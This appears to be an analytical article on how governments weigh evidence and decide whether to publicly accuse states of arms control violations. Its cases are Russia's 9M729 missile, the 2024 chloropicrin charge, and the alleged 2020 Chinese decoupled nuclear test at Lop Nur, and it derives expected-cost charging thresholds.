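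| OPCW on Douma, 2023 | Team finds facts; member states judge compliance | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | A long report with methods and tests, partly redacted |
| IAEA on Iran, 2025 | Secretariat reports; Board votes | "Non-compliance"; "not able to verify" there was no diversion | The resolution and the director general's report |
| International Court of Justice | Judges | "Fully conclusive" for the gravest charges | Reasoned judgments |

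Separating fact-finders from accusers makes it harder for one government to shape both the evidence and the verdict, but the verdict is still political. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the 2025 resolution on Iran and then voted on it, while Russia and China opposed it. Governments outside the dispute could still read the same technical report and vote for themselves, which they cannot do with a US compliance finding.

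The separation causes delays. The United States published its Damascus assessment nine days after the attack, while the OPCW team named those responsible for the Douma attack almost five years after it happened. The Board waited again before acting on its finding about Iran. Reporting the breach to the Security Council required a separate resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the countries behind the 2025 finding said they had delayed the report to give Iran time to change course.

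The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors had not been able to visit the damaged sites since. Iran now argued that the fighting made inspections impossible. That might excuse some of the later lack of access, but not the failures before June 2025 on which the Board had based its finding.

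Governments can publish their methods and still report quickly. France released its chemical analysis of the Khan Sheikhoun attack about three weeks afterwards. The Trench suggested in 2013 that governments could disclose how many samples they had tested, where the samples came from and what the tests left unresolved, without endangering their sources. Publishing an intercepted call, however, could show the speaker how a foreign service was listening.

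Secrecy makes it harder for a government to persuade people who cannot see the evidence. According to Day, Cameron had seen all the intelligence on Damascus, but members of parliament had only the letter and its short summary. On the date of the letter, the House of Commons voted against the government's motion on military action. Many members had other objections, including memories of the Iraq war, so more published evidence might not have changed the result.

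## Deciding whether to accuse in public

A government that has found a violation still has to decide whether to publicly accuse the other state of breaking an obligation or commitment. US officials can publish the finding in the annual compliance report, keep it in the classified annexes, or raise it privately with the other state first.

The April 2025 edition of the report contains no numerical threshold for accusing a country in public, and no official appears to have stated one in testimony or memoirs. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's top arms control official under President Barack Obama, came closest when she explained why the United States took until 2014 to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty. She told a House hearing that the administration "simply did not know until later in the test series" that Russia was launching the missile from the ground, according to PJ Media's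 *Russia's INF Treaty Violations Pose Potential Threat to U.S., Congress Told* (2015). The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so officials lacked an essential fact. Her account covers only one case and doesn't include how sure officials had to be of that fact before they accused Russia.

The decision to accuse may have no fixed probability threshold because the people who estimate the probabilities do not make the decision. Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, said in a November 2018 press briefing that policy officials from several agencies ultimately make compliance determinations (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* likewise describes verification as a judgment "made at the political level". Intelligence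 analysts who estimate the chance that a missile flew too far cannot decide how much risk of a false accusation a president should accept.

### Evidence standards in sanctions laws

Congress has written evidence standards into some sanctions laws. These standards mostly determine when officials must start looking into a case, and they set no level of proof for the final decision.

A 1991 U.S. law on chemical and biological weapons, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, applies when "persuasive information" indicates the "substantial possibility" that a foreign government has used such weapons or made substantial preparations to use them. The President then has 60 days to determine whether that government used them in violation of international law, or used lethal ones against its own people. If the President determines that it did, the law requires sanctions.

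A possibility can be substantial at well below 50 percent, so the President may have to examine a case long before anyone is sure. But the law does not specify how strong the evidence must be for the determination itself. It lists what the President must consider:

- physical and circumstantial evidence;
- information from alleged victims, witnesses and independent observers;
- whether the accused government had access to the weapons;
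- official and unofficial statements;
- whether that government will let UN fact-finders or other outside investigators in.

The law gives these items no weights. Preparations can also start the 60-day clock, but only actual use can lead to the sanctions.

The *Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* sets a lower standard of evidence. The President must report to Congress every "foreign person" about whom there is "credible information indicating" a transfer of listed goods, services or technology to or from one of the three countries. A single believable shipping record might meet that standard. A "foreign person" can be an individual, a company or a government body that operates as a business.

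Congress offset this low bar with protections for the accused in the original law, the *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000*. The President may classify the report. He may choose not to impose penalties, but must then explain why in writing. He can exempt a company that did not know what it was transferring, or whose goods did not materially contribute to a weapons program. Congress also urged him to contact the accused, or their governments, so that they could offer "explanatory, exculpatory, or other additional information". The law requires a public notice only when he imposes penalties, so "credible information" is the standard for reporting a company to Congress, not for accusing it in public.

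Another section of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of State to be much more suspicious when judging whether a proposed arms control agreement could be verified. The secretary must "assume that all measures of concealment not expressly prohibited could be employed". This assumption is sensible for testing whether cheating could go undetected, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation, because anyone who assumes perfect concealment can explain away a complete lack of evidence.

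### The 2024 charge over chemical weapons in Ukraine

The State Department applied the 1991 law to Russia in the spring of 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls Against Russia and Belarus* (2024), the department had reported on April 4 that Russia was using riot control agents, such as tear gas, against Ukrainian forces. Police may use these chemicals, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them as a method of warfare.

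On April 25 the U.S. State Department's acting under secretary for political affairs, who held delegated authority, determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in violation of international law (Federal Register, 2024). The department announced the determination on May 1 and named the chemical as chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in World War I.

The department's announcement stated Russia's use of the chemicals as a fact and included a likelihood term only for the motive. *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024) quotes the department as saying that a desire to dislodge Ukrainian troops from fortified positions "probably" drove the use.

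The law's 60-day deadline may be loose in practice. Ukraine's military said in February 2024 that Russia had used chloropicrin throughout 2023, but the 60 days begin only when an official considers such information persuasive.

The department did not specify where or when Russia had used chloropicrin, according to Meduza's *U.S. accuses Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2024). The Russian ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, called the accusation "absolutely odious and unsubstantiated". Without a date or a place, outsiders could not check the charge, and Russia could not have answered it with specifics even if it was innocent.

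Six days after the announcement, the OPCW's staff said that the allegations Russia and Ukraine had reported to them remained "insufficiently substantiated". This did not directly contradict the United States, which may have had evidence the OPCW had not seen. No member state had asked the OPCW to investigate. OPCW experts made a first assistance visit to Ukraine in July 2024, but they went to deliver 70 gas and vapor detectors and train emergency workers, according to *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* (Rozei, 2024).

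The U.S. State Department later published some evidence without revealing secrets. Its *Russia Spreads Disinformation to Cover Up Its Use of Chemical Weapons* (2024) cites Russian soldiers and pro-Kremlin media who bragged about using riot control agents. An admission from the accused side is strong evidence, but boasts about riot control agents do not show that anyone used chloropicrin.

The charge probably had little practical effect. The United States had already imposed broad export controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion, and the department partly waived the sanctions that the 1991 law required. In November 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of nine chemicals that Russia could use to make riot control agents and chloropicrin. It expected the restriction to produce ten more license applications a year.

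### Deriving the charging threshold

A government can use probability theory to work out how sure it should be before it accuses another state, if it can compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a violation, F the harm from a false accusation and M the harm from staying silent about a real violation. For now, assume that accusing a real violator and staying silent about an innocent state do no harm.

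| | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse | 0 | F |
| Stay silent | M | 0 |

If the government accuses, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, its expected cost is p × M. Accusing is better when:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

F < p × (F + M)

p > F / (F + M)

The right side of the last line is the charging threshold. If a false charge does nine times as much harm as silence about a real violation, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. If they do equal harm, it is 50 percent. If silence does three times as much harm as a false charge, it is 25 percent, so the government should sometimes accuse a state that is probably innocent.

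In the earlier example of suspicious purchases, one indicator raised the probability of a violation to 67 percent, which is too low for a public accusation if the threshold is 90 percent. A second, independent indicator would raise it to 97 percent, but one from the same supplier's records would raise it only to 79 percent. Officials who did not notice the shared source would treat the two indicators as independent and accuse the state when they should have waited.

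A false accusation can provoke retaliation, damage an agreement that was working, and make the government less credible the next time it accuses someone. Staying silent about a real violation can let the cheater gain an advantage and tempt others to cheat too. But the harm from silence includes only what an accusation would have prevented. If the accused state would carry on regardless and no other government would respond, that harm is small even when the violation is dangerous.

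No government is known to calculate its threshold this way, and officials could only guess at F and M. The formula still helps separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about consequences. Two officials who both see an 80 percent chance of a violation can disagree about whether to announce it because one is more worried about losing the treaty.

### Stakes, allies and remedies

Higher stakes can raise or lower the threshold. If a state has a secret biological weapons program, silence could leave its neighbors unprepared. But a false charge could encourage them to start programs of their own. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same. The International Court of Justice's demand for stronger proof of graver charges makes sense if the harm from a false charge (F) grows faster than the harm from staying silent about a real violation (M).

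Governments can also take precautions before they are sure enough to accuse anyone. Buying extra vaccines because of a false alarm does much less harm than making a false public charge, so a government might buy the vaccines at a 20 percent probability of a violation and make the charge only at 90 percent.

A public charge achieves little if allies don't believe it. Suppose a false charge would do as much harm as a true one would do good if everyone believed it, so the threshold for accusing is 50 percent. If doubts among allies cut the benefit to a quarter, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80 percent. Such doubts are common. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2018) names radically different perceptions of non-compliance as a major reason attempts to resolve alleged breaches have failed.

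*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study of four historical cases, also found disagreement among allies about violations. Britain and France often disagreed about German violations of the Treaty of Versailles in the 1920s, and Germany exploited their differences. US allies doubted that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was a serious violation. The United States still succeeded in that case, partly because the treaty had only two parties, so it did not need its allies to keep up the pressure. Four cases are a small sample, and the study included only states that had cheated, so it cannot show how often fear of being accused prevents cheating.

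A charge prevents more harm if governments have already agreed on sanctions or other responses, which raises M and lowers the threshold. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations and possible responses in advance, partly because visible preparations could deter a potential cheater. However, a severe automatic penalty would also raise F, because an innocent state would suffer it after a false charge. The 1991 law reduces this risk by allowing sanctions to be waived.

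A charge can also have a cost that the government pays whether or not it is right, such as the loss of an intelligence source. If C is that cost, accusing is better than silence when:

(1 − p) × F + C < p × M

p > (F + C) / (F + M)

If F is 3 and M is 2, the threshold for accusing is 60 percent when C is 0, 80 percent when C is 1, and 100 percent when C is 2. In the last case, the government should stay silent even if it is nearly certain that the other state cheated. A well-informed government's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has found nothing.

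A government can also stay silent for now and accuse later. If it plans to decide again in six months, silence causes only the harm that would come from six months of delay. This smaller M raises the threshold for an immediate accusation. Waiting helps most when confidence is low, because new evidence is then most likely to move the estimate across the threshold. In the meantime, the government can approach the other state privately and give it a chance to stop without public embarrassment. The United States tried this with Russia over the INF Treaty.

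### Russia's 9M729 missile

Russia violated the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile it calls the 9M729. The United States released its case in pieces over more than four years.

| Date | What the United States made public | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had violated the ban on ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers | The missile's name, its test history and the evidence |
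| March 2017 | Russia had begun to deploy the missile | Its Russian name and test history |
| November 2017 | The name 9M729 | How Russia had tested it |
| November 2018 | The developer, the test method and the deployment of "multiple battalions" | The dates and distances of individual flights, and how the United States detected them |

Coats said that Russia probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s. It started flight tests in 2008, according to a briefing by the U.S. State Department (2018), and finished them by 2015. The INF Treaty allowed a state to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one.

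Each flight looked lawful on its own. The long one could have been a test of a naval missile, and the short one a test of a permitted short-range missile. Together they were strong evidence of a violation only if analysts could show that both used the same missile. Russia made this harder by testing similar, permitted missiles at the same site. The difficulty fits Gottemoeller's explanation for the delay.

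According to testimony quoted by PJ Media, the relevant information dates from 2011, three years after the missile's first flight. The Obama administration first briefed Congress on its concerns late that year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015), and raised them with Russia in 2013. After press reports in January 2014, the State Department publicly confirmed that it had concerns and was reviewing the matter, but it did not formally accuse Russia until July. Delaying the accusation probably did less harm while Russia was still testing the missile than it would have after deployment. But the private talks did not persuade Russia to stop.

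In 2014, the State Department publicly stated which rule of the INF Treaty Russia had broken. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016) notes that the department gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence.

Officials disclosed slightly more at a House hearing that December. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, said a military assessment had found that the missile would threaten the United States and its allies if Russia developed and deployed it. Gottemoeller testified that Russia was developing a banned missile but did not say that it had deployed one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Explores INF Responses*. The State Department repeated its finding of a violation in May 2015, and Gottemoeller (2015) told members of Congress that they were also receiving a separate report on the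 violation every 90 days.

Russia denied the charge, asked for more information and made accusations of its own. The State Department later said that US officials had raised the issue in about 30 detailed engagements and confronted Russia with evidence, but that Russian officials had "feigned ignorance". The public had no way to judge whether Russia really did not know which missile the United States meant.

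On March 8, 2017, General Paul Selva, the second most senior US military officer, confirmed in testimony press reports that Russia had begun to deploy a missile believed to violate the INF Treaty (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2017). On November 29, Christopher Ford, then on the National Security Council staff, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 (CSIS, *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*).

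Coats said that Russia did not admit the missile existed until the United States published the missile's name. Russia then argued that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. Publishing the name narrowed the dispute to the missile's range, which years of private talks had failed to do. This suggests that the United States might have gained from publishing the name earlier.

President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw from the INF Treaty, but Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, did not describe how Russia had tested the missile until late November. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018), this was the most detailed US description of the violation up to then. Earlier that week, Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, had set out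 Russia's position at a press conference and repeated its charges against the United States. These concerned US armed drones, target missiles used in missile defense tests, and a land-based missile launcher.

The timing weakened the US effort to persuade others. Coats presented the evidence as background to a decision Trump had already announced, so skeptics could suspect that the administration had chosen evidence to fit the decision.

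**Allied endorsement.** Coats planned to brief NATO defense and intelligence officials in Brussels that week, according to Space Daily's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. On December 4 NATO's foreign ministers publicly endorsed the finding that Russia had violated the treaty. Their support shows that governments with access to secret briefings believed the charge, or at least that none would dispute it openly.

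It is weaker evidence that NATO allies agreed with the US response. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that NATO had preferred to stay in the treaty and press Russia to comply, but changed its position to avoid an open conflict with Washington.

In January 2019 Russia's defense ministry showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launch canister that it said belonged to the 9M729. The ministry gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometers. The United States and several allies did not attend. The empty canister could not show the missile's range, which depends on its engine and fuel. Russia could have answered the US case more directly by explaining the long flights from the fixed launcher, but Coats said Russia had refused to answer questions about them.

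The United States and Russia both suspended their obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the United States formally withdrew on August 2. The State Department didn't release its full compliance report for 2018, which gave more background on the Russian missile, until August 22 (Bugos 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*). By then, it was too late to use the added detail to press Russia to return to the treaty.

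The public charge did not bring Russia back into compliance, but the United States was not necessarily wrong to make it. The Federation of American Scientists agreed that Russia had probably violated the treaty and objected mainly to the US withdrawal, which left Russia legally free to deploy more of the missiles. The US government called the withdrawal a remedy for Russia's breach.

A government can accuse another of violating a treaty without leaving the treaty itself. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* notes that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a violation over the Krasnoyarsk radar but continued to observe the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. A government willing to stay in the treaty after making a charge has less to lose if the charge is false, so it can accept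 a lower threshold of evidence.

### How much evidence to publish

The Federation of American Scientists complained in 2020 that the State Department had put details of its nuclear testing allegations against Russia and China in a classified annex and published no proof. It also warned that opponents of arms control were citing the allegations as "evidence" of cheating. Repetition of this kind can make an unsupported charge more credible even when no new evidence has appeared.

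Officials have a serious reason to withhold evidence. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information about the missile "in an effort to determine how the United States detected the violation". Releasing more might have helped the United States prove this violation, but if Russia had learned which sensor or informant exposed its tests, it could have hidden later ones.

This reply is more convincing for some facts than for others. Coats also said that the United States had given Russia detailed information about the flights, so keeping those facts from the public could not hide them from Russia. Secrecy might still have protected methods that the United States was using against other countries, or helped Russia to back down quietly. The argument about helping Russia back down became much weaker in July 2014, when the United States made the charge public.

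Secrecy also makes it harder to show that politics did not shape a finding. According to Bugos, a shorter version of the compliance report in April 2019 led to a dispute in Congress over whether the administration had politicized intelligence on Iran and other countries. Members of Congress can read the classified annexes, but readers who see only the public version have to trust the officials whose motives are in question.

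The charging threshold can help a government compare keeping its evidence secret with publishing it. Suppose a false charge would do 3 units of harm, and a true charge would prevent 4 units of harm if every relevant government believed it. Without published evidence, only a quarter of them believe it, so M is 1 and the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent. Publishing the evidence would convince three-quarters of them and raise M to 3, but would do 0.5 units of harm by damaging sources. The threshold would fall to (3 + 0.5) / (3 + 3), or about 58 percent.

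If C, the damage to sources, were 2 units instead, it would equal the largest possible gain from disclosure, and the government should keep the evidence secret. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of C, and outsiders usually have to trust officials' estimate of it.

Governments can reduce that risk by choosing evidence that reveals little about their methods. They can publish a missile's name without explaining how they learned it, or use the accused state's own statements, as the State Department did with the Russian boasts about riot control agents. They can also brief allies in private, although this does little to persuade neutral governments and the public. Seismic data, which US officials cited in their 2026 charge against China, can be easier to share because other countries can check the signal with their own seismic stations.

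## The nuclear testing allegations against China and Russia

Outsiders can check part of the 2026 charge against China, because US officials gave a date, a place and a seismic station. The officials say China's military set off a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. They also say China hid the test by *decoupling*, or firing an explosion inside a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic signal. The United States also accuses Russia of secret tests, but does not appear to have given the public a date or a signal for any of them.

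### From "probably" to flat accusations

In May 2019 the director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield nuclear tests in breach of its moratorium. The U.S. government later dropped the word "probably". The State Department's annual report has "consistently stated" that Russia has not adhered to its moratorium, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a CSIS analysis by Rodgers and Bermudez.

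The 2025 edition nevertheless grades Russia's testing as an adherence concern, a category used for cases without a determination. Both statements could be right if the department is sure about older tests and unsure about recent ones. In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, reaffirmed that Russia had tested secretly in the past, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

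Very small Russian tests would leave little evidence for outsiders to check. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) cites a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study that found monitors could detect explosions equivalent to 10 tons of TNT or less at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. But Soviet scientists ran some experiments inside steel vessels, called *Kolba*, that could contain explosions equivalent to up to 50 kilograms of TNT. That is a two-hundredth of 10 tons, so evidence of such a test would have to come from spies, intercepts or other secret sources.

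The wording on China didn't become steadily firmer.

| Date | Who | US wording on China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | DIA director | "continues to use explosive containment chambers" at its test site |
| June 2019 | DIA | Activities are "inconsistent with the commitments undertaken by" the United States, Britain and France |
| August 2019 | State Department | "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" |
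| June 2020 | State Department | Activities "raise concerns regarding its adherence" to the zero-yield standard |
| April 2025 | State Department | Still an adherence concern, with no new issue in the unclassified text |
| February 6, 2026 | Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno | "has conducted nuclear explosive tests", including one on June 22, 2020 |

The 2019 statements are weaker accusations against China than they seem. "Tests or experiments" could include subcritical experiments, which the United States allows itself to conduct, and the DIA judged China against other countries' commitments rather than China's own. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's speech the first direct US accusation that China violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty.

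The milder 2020 finding listed possible preparations to run Lop Nur all year, containment chambers, extensive digging, and frequent interruptions in data from monitoring stations in China. Ford, who helped prepare the report, says those sentences were "all we had permission to say about China at the time". He adds that officials had drafted and cleared the report before June 22 and that a classified annex held more. The public wording was therefore a poor guide to what officials believed. But if the annex was also finished before June 22, it can support only the claim of a wider pattern of Chinese testing, not the claim of a test on that day.

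More than five years passed before the United States made the specific charge in public. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that US experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have taught analysts how to recognize a hidden test in older data. The government may also have just decided to publish. DiNanno spoke the day after New START expired and about three months after President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the charge.

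### The signal of June 22, 2020

The Makanchi station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, recorded the signal at 09:18 GMT, with a magnitude of about 2.75. On February 17, Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts (Ammon News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, but Yeaw told a disarmament conference on February 23 that the signal pointed to a "single fire explosion", according to the Vienna research center VCDNP (2026).

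Makanchi is part of the network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses to monitor the world for nuclear explosions. On February 6, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the network had detected no event on the day of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On February 17, he added that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart, and that it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from that data alone. He said that the network can detect tests of roughly 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that level.

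NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found the 09:18 signal. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel, were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An explosion tends to produce this pattern because it pushes outward in all directions. An earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves, but their strength varies with direction, so they can be weak at a given station. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce a similar signal at a single station and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

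The region has natural earthquakes. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) maps many earthquakes from the 1990s alongside China's last ten documented tests. Rodgers and Bermudez found a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometers from Lop Nur later on June 22, 2020, though they consider it unlikely to be related to the test site.

It is also unclear where the signal came from. Yeaw placed the event "right near" China's nuclear facility. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by Philipp Rombach for a German foreign policy institute, puts it beneath the test site. But the CTBTO located both events more than 100 kilometers from the site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). NORSAR said nobody could tightly constrain the location, so the CTBTO's estimate does not rule out a Chinese test, but it weakens any argument that the signal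 must have been a test because it came from a test site.

The 12-second gap between the two events has no agreed explanation either. SWP interprets the second event as the cavity collapsing after the explosion, and sees this as supporting the allegation. That interpretation requires both events to have come from the same place. A collapse would also suggest that the explosion had badly strained the cavity walls, whereas decoupling works best when the walls hold. Two small earthquakes or two unrelated blasts could also explain the gap.

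### The decoupling calculation

In an ordinary underground test, the surrounding rock absorbs the blast directly and carries energy away as seismic waves. Seismologists call such an explosion *fully coupled*. If the device explodes in a large cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, and far less reaches the rock.

Let A be the apparent yield, meaning the size of a fully coupled explosion that would produce the observed signal. Let D be the decoupling factor, which is the number of times by which the cavity reduces the apparent yield. The true yield W is then:

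W = D × A

Yeaw put A at 10 tons, or 5 tons of conventional explosive. With D = 70, W is 70 × 10 = 700 tons.

The factor of 70 is the largest decoupling factor on record and comes from a test in a salt dome. Liang reports that a 2012 National Academy study gave an expected factor of only 20 to 40 in rock, and that China tested at Lop Nur in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site suitable for decoupling because it is "built into a salt lake", but the tunnel area they examined in satellite images is where China reportedly carried out underground tests. That study's range is therefore the safer guide, and it gives a yield of 200 to 400 tons.

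The value of 10 tons for A is itself an estimate. Seismologists often use a slope in which magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. With that slope, an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change A by a factor of about 2.5, so A could be anywhere from 4 to 25 tons.

| Decoupling factor | W if A is 4 tons | W if A is 10 tons | W if A is 25 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cavity) | 4 | 10 | 25 |
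| 20 (low end for rock) | 80 | 200 | 500 |
| 40 (high end for rock) | 160 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 70 (salt) | 280 | 700 | 1,750 |

Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, gave Brumfiel a similar range. He said the signal would match an explosion of perhaps tens of tons without a cavity, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one.

The calculation shows that the CTBTO could miss a test of hundreds of tons, the size DiNanno said China had prepared for. On the same slope, a fully coupled 700-ton explosion would have had a magnitude of about 4.1, but in a salt cavity it would have looked like a 10-ton explosion, one-fiftieth of the CTBTO's threshold. The organization's failure to identify a test would be expected whether or not China held one, so it does not refute the US charge.

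But the same signal could have come from a 10-ton nuclear explosion without a cavity, a 5-ton conventional blast or a small earthquake. Inferring a 700-ton nuclear test from magnitude 2.75 requires assuming that the event was an explosion, that it was nuclear, that it took place in a cavity, and that the cavity muffled the blast as well as the best one on record. The signal gives some support to the first assumption and almost none to the other three.

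A yield of 200 to 400 tons assumes that the explosion took place in a cavity. Without a cavity, only about 5 tons of conventional explosive would produce the same signal, and the United States set off 16 tons in a Nevada tunnel in September 2026. SWP overlooks this when it argues that the yield "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller.

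### Reasons to believe the charge, and to doubt it

Ford argues that US officials are "clearly not relying just on seismic data", because nobody could tell from one small signal that China was preparing further tests or how large they were meant to be. DiNanno also spoke of "tests" in the plural. This is a good argument that the government has other evidence, but it doesn't show how good that evidence is. Yeaw declined to answer when Brumfiel asked whether there was any intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

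Ford previously held the posts that DiNanno and Yeaw now hold. DiNanno once reported to him, and Yeaw ran an office under him in the George W. Bush administration, so Ford's endorsement is not independent. He has also argued since at least 2024 for small US tests of the kind that officials believe Russia and perhaps China have conducted.

Some support comes from people with less at stake. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that he takes the claim seriously. Satellite images show larger equipment areas, more housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur in recent years. But the United States also maintains tunnels for subcritical experiments, and SWP notes similar construction at the US and Russian test sites.

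China also had something to gain from testing. It had conducted only 45 tests by 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal. According to the 2012 National Academy study, as Liang reports it, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a state improve its warhead designs. Yeaw said that nations do not take such risks "without an expectation of significant gain". These potential gains explain why China might have tested, but they are not evidence that it did.

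Rodgers and Bermudez found no trace of a test. Satellite images of the northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, showed no significant changes, and the seismic databases they searched listed no event at the site on the day of the alleged test. Both results are weak evidence that no test took place. A test in an existing tunnel need not change the surface, the site is large, and the databases evidently lacked a signal that two monitoring organizations later confirmed.

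They also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957 a US safety test called Coulomb-C, which was not meant to produce much of a nuclear explosion, yielded 500 tons. A Chinese test could also have yielded more than intended. It would still not meet the zero-yield standard, but it would not fit DiNanno's claim that the military hid tests it knew to be forbidden. SWP considers an accident plausible only if the 2020 event was the only one.

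China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for renewed US testing. The second claim has some basis. The US moratorium allows a return to testing if another state tests, according to SWP, and Trump had already announced such a return. A finding against China would give officials who wanted to test a justification. But a motive to accuse does not make the accusation false, and China has published no data or alternative explanation of the signal.

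SWP concludes that the evidence is inconclusive but that Germany should take the charge seriously. It goes too far in adding that there would be "strong grounds for concluding" that the event was a test if China does not respond transparently. China is secretive about its nuclear program in general, and both China and Russia turned down an invitation from the Biden administration to observe activities at the Nevada test site. If China would refuse to open Lop Nur whether or not it had tested, its refusal is weak evidence of a test.

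### The grade that the public evidence supports

Much depends on how the United States chose June 22. Suppose, for illustration, that small events with explosion-like waves occur by chance near Lop Nur about once a year, that the station would record a decoupled test 90 percent of the time, and that analysts start with a 10 percent probability that China tested.

If secret intelligence had already pointed to June 22, the probability of a chance signal on that day would be about 1 in 365. The likelihood ratio would be 0.90 / (1/365), or about 330, and the probability of a test would rise to about 97 percent.

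If analysts instead found the date by searching a year of seismic records, they would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one such signal if China had not tested, and about a 96 percent chance if it had. The likelihood ratio would be 0.96 / 0.63, or about 1.5, and the probability of a test would rise only to about 14 percent.

The same signal could therefore be nearly decisive or nearly worthless as evidence. Ford believes the United States knew beforehand that China was preparing to test, which would favor the higher figure. US officials have not said publicly whether any other evidence pointed to that day.

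The public evidence alone justifies grading China's conduct as an adherence concern. The signal, the construction and China's lack of openness give reason to believe that it may have broken its moratorium. For a finding of non-adherence, officials would have to rule out both an earthquake and a conventional explosion, and the published data from one station are not enough to do that. Officials with good intelligence about the date could reasonably go further, but their readers would have to take the stronger conclusion on trust. The public case against Russia is weaker because it includes no specific event to assess.

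The grade matters because the United States might respond to the charge by resuming tests. Ford wants it to run small tests until China and Russia stop. SWP opposes a return to underground testing, as do Rodgers and Bermudez, because the United States already has far more test data than China and would learn less from each new test. If they are right and the charge is false, the United States could resume testing in response to a test that never happened, and so help China improve its weapons. This risk is a reason to set a high threshold for making such a charge.

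### Talks, site visits and a tunnel in Nevada

US officials told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that the administration had also been holding private talks with China about its growing arsenal and the alleged test. The talks took place on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026).

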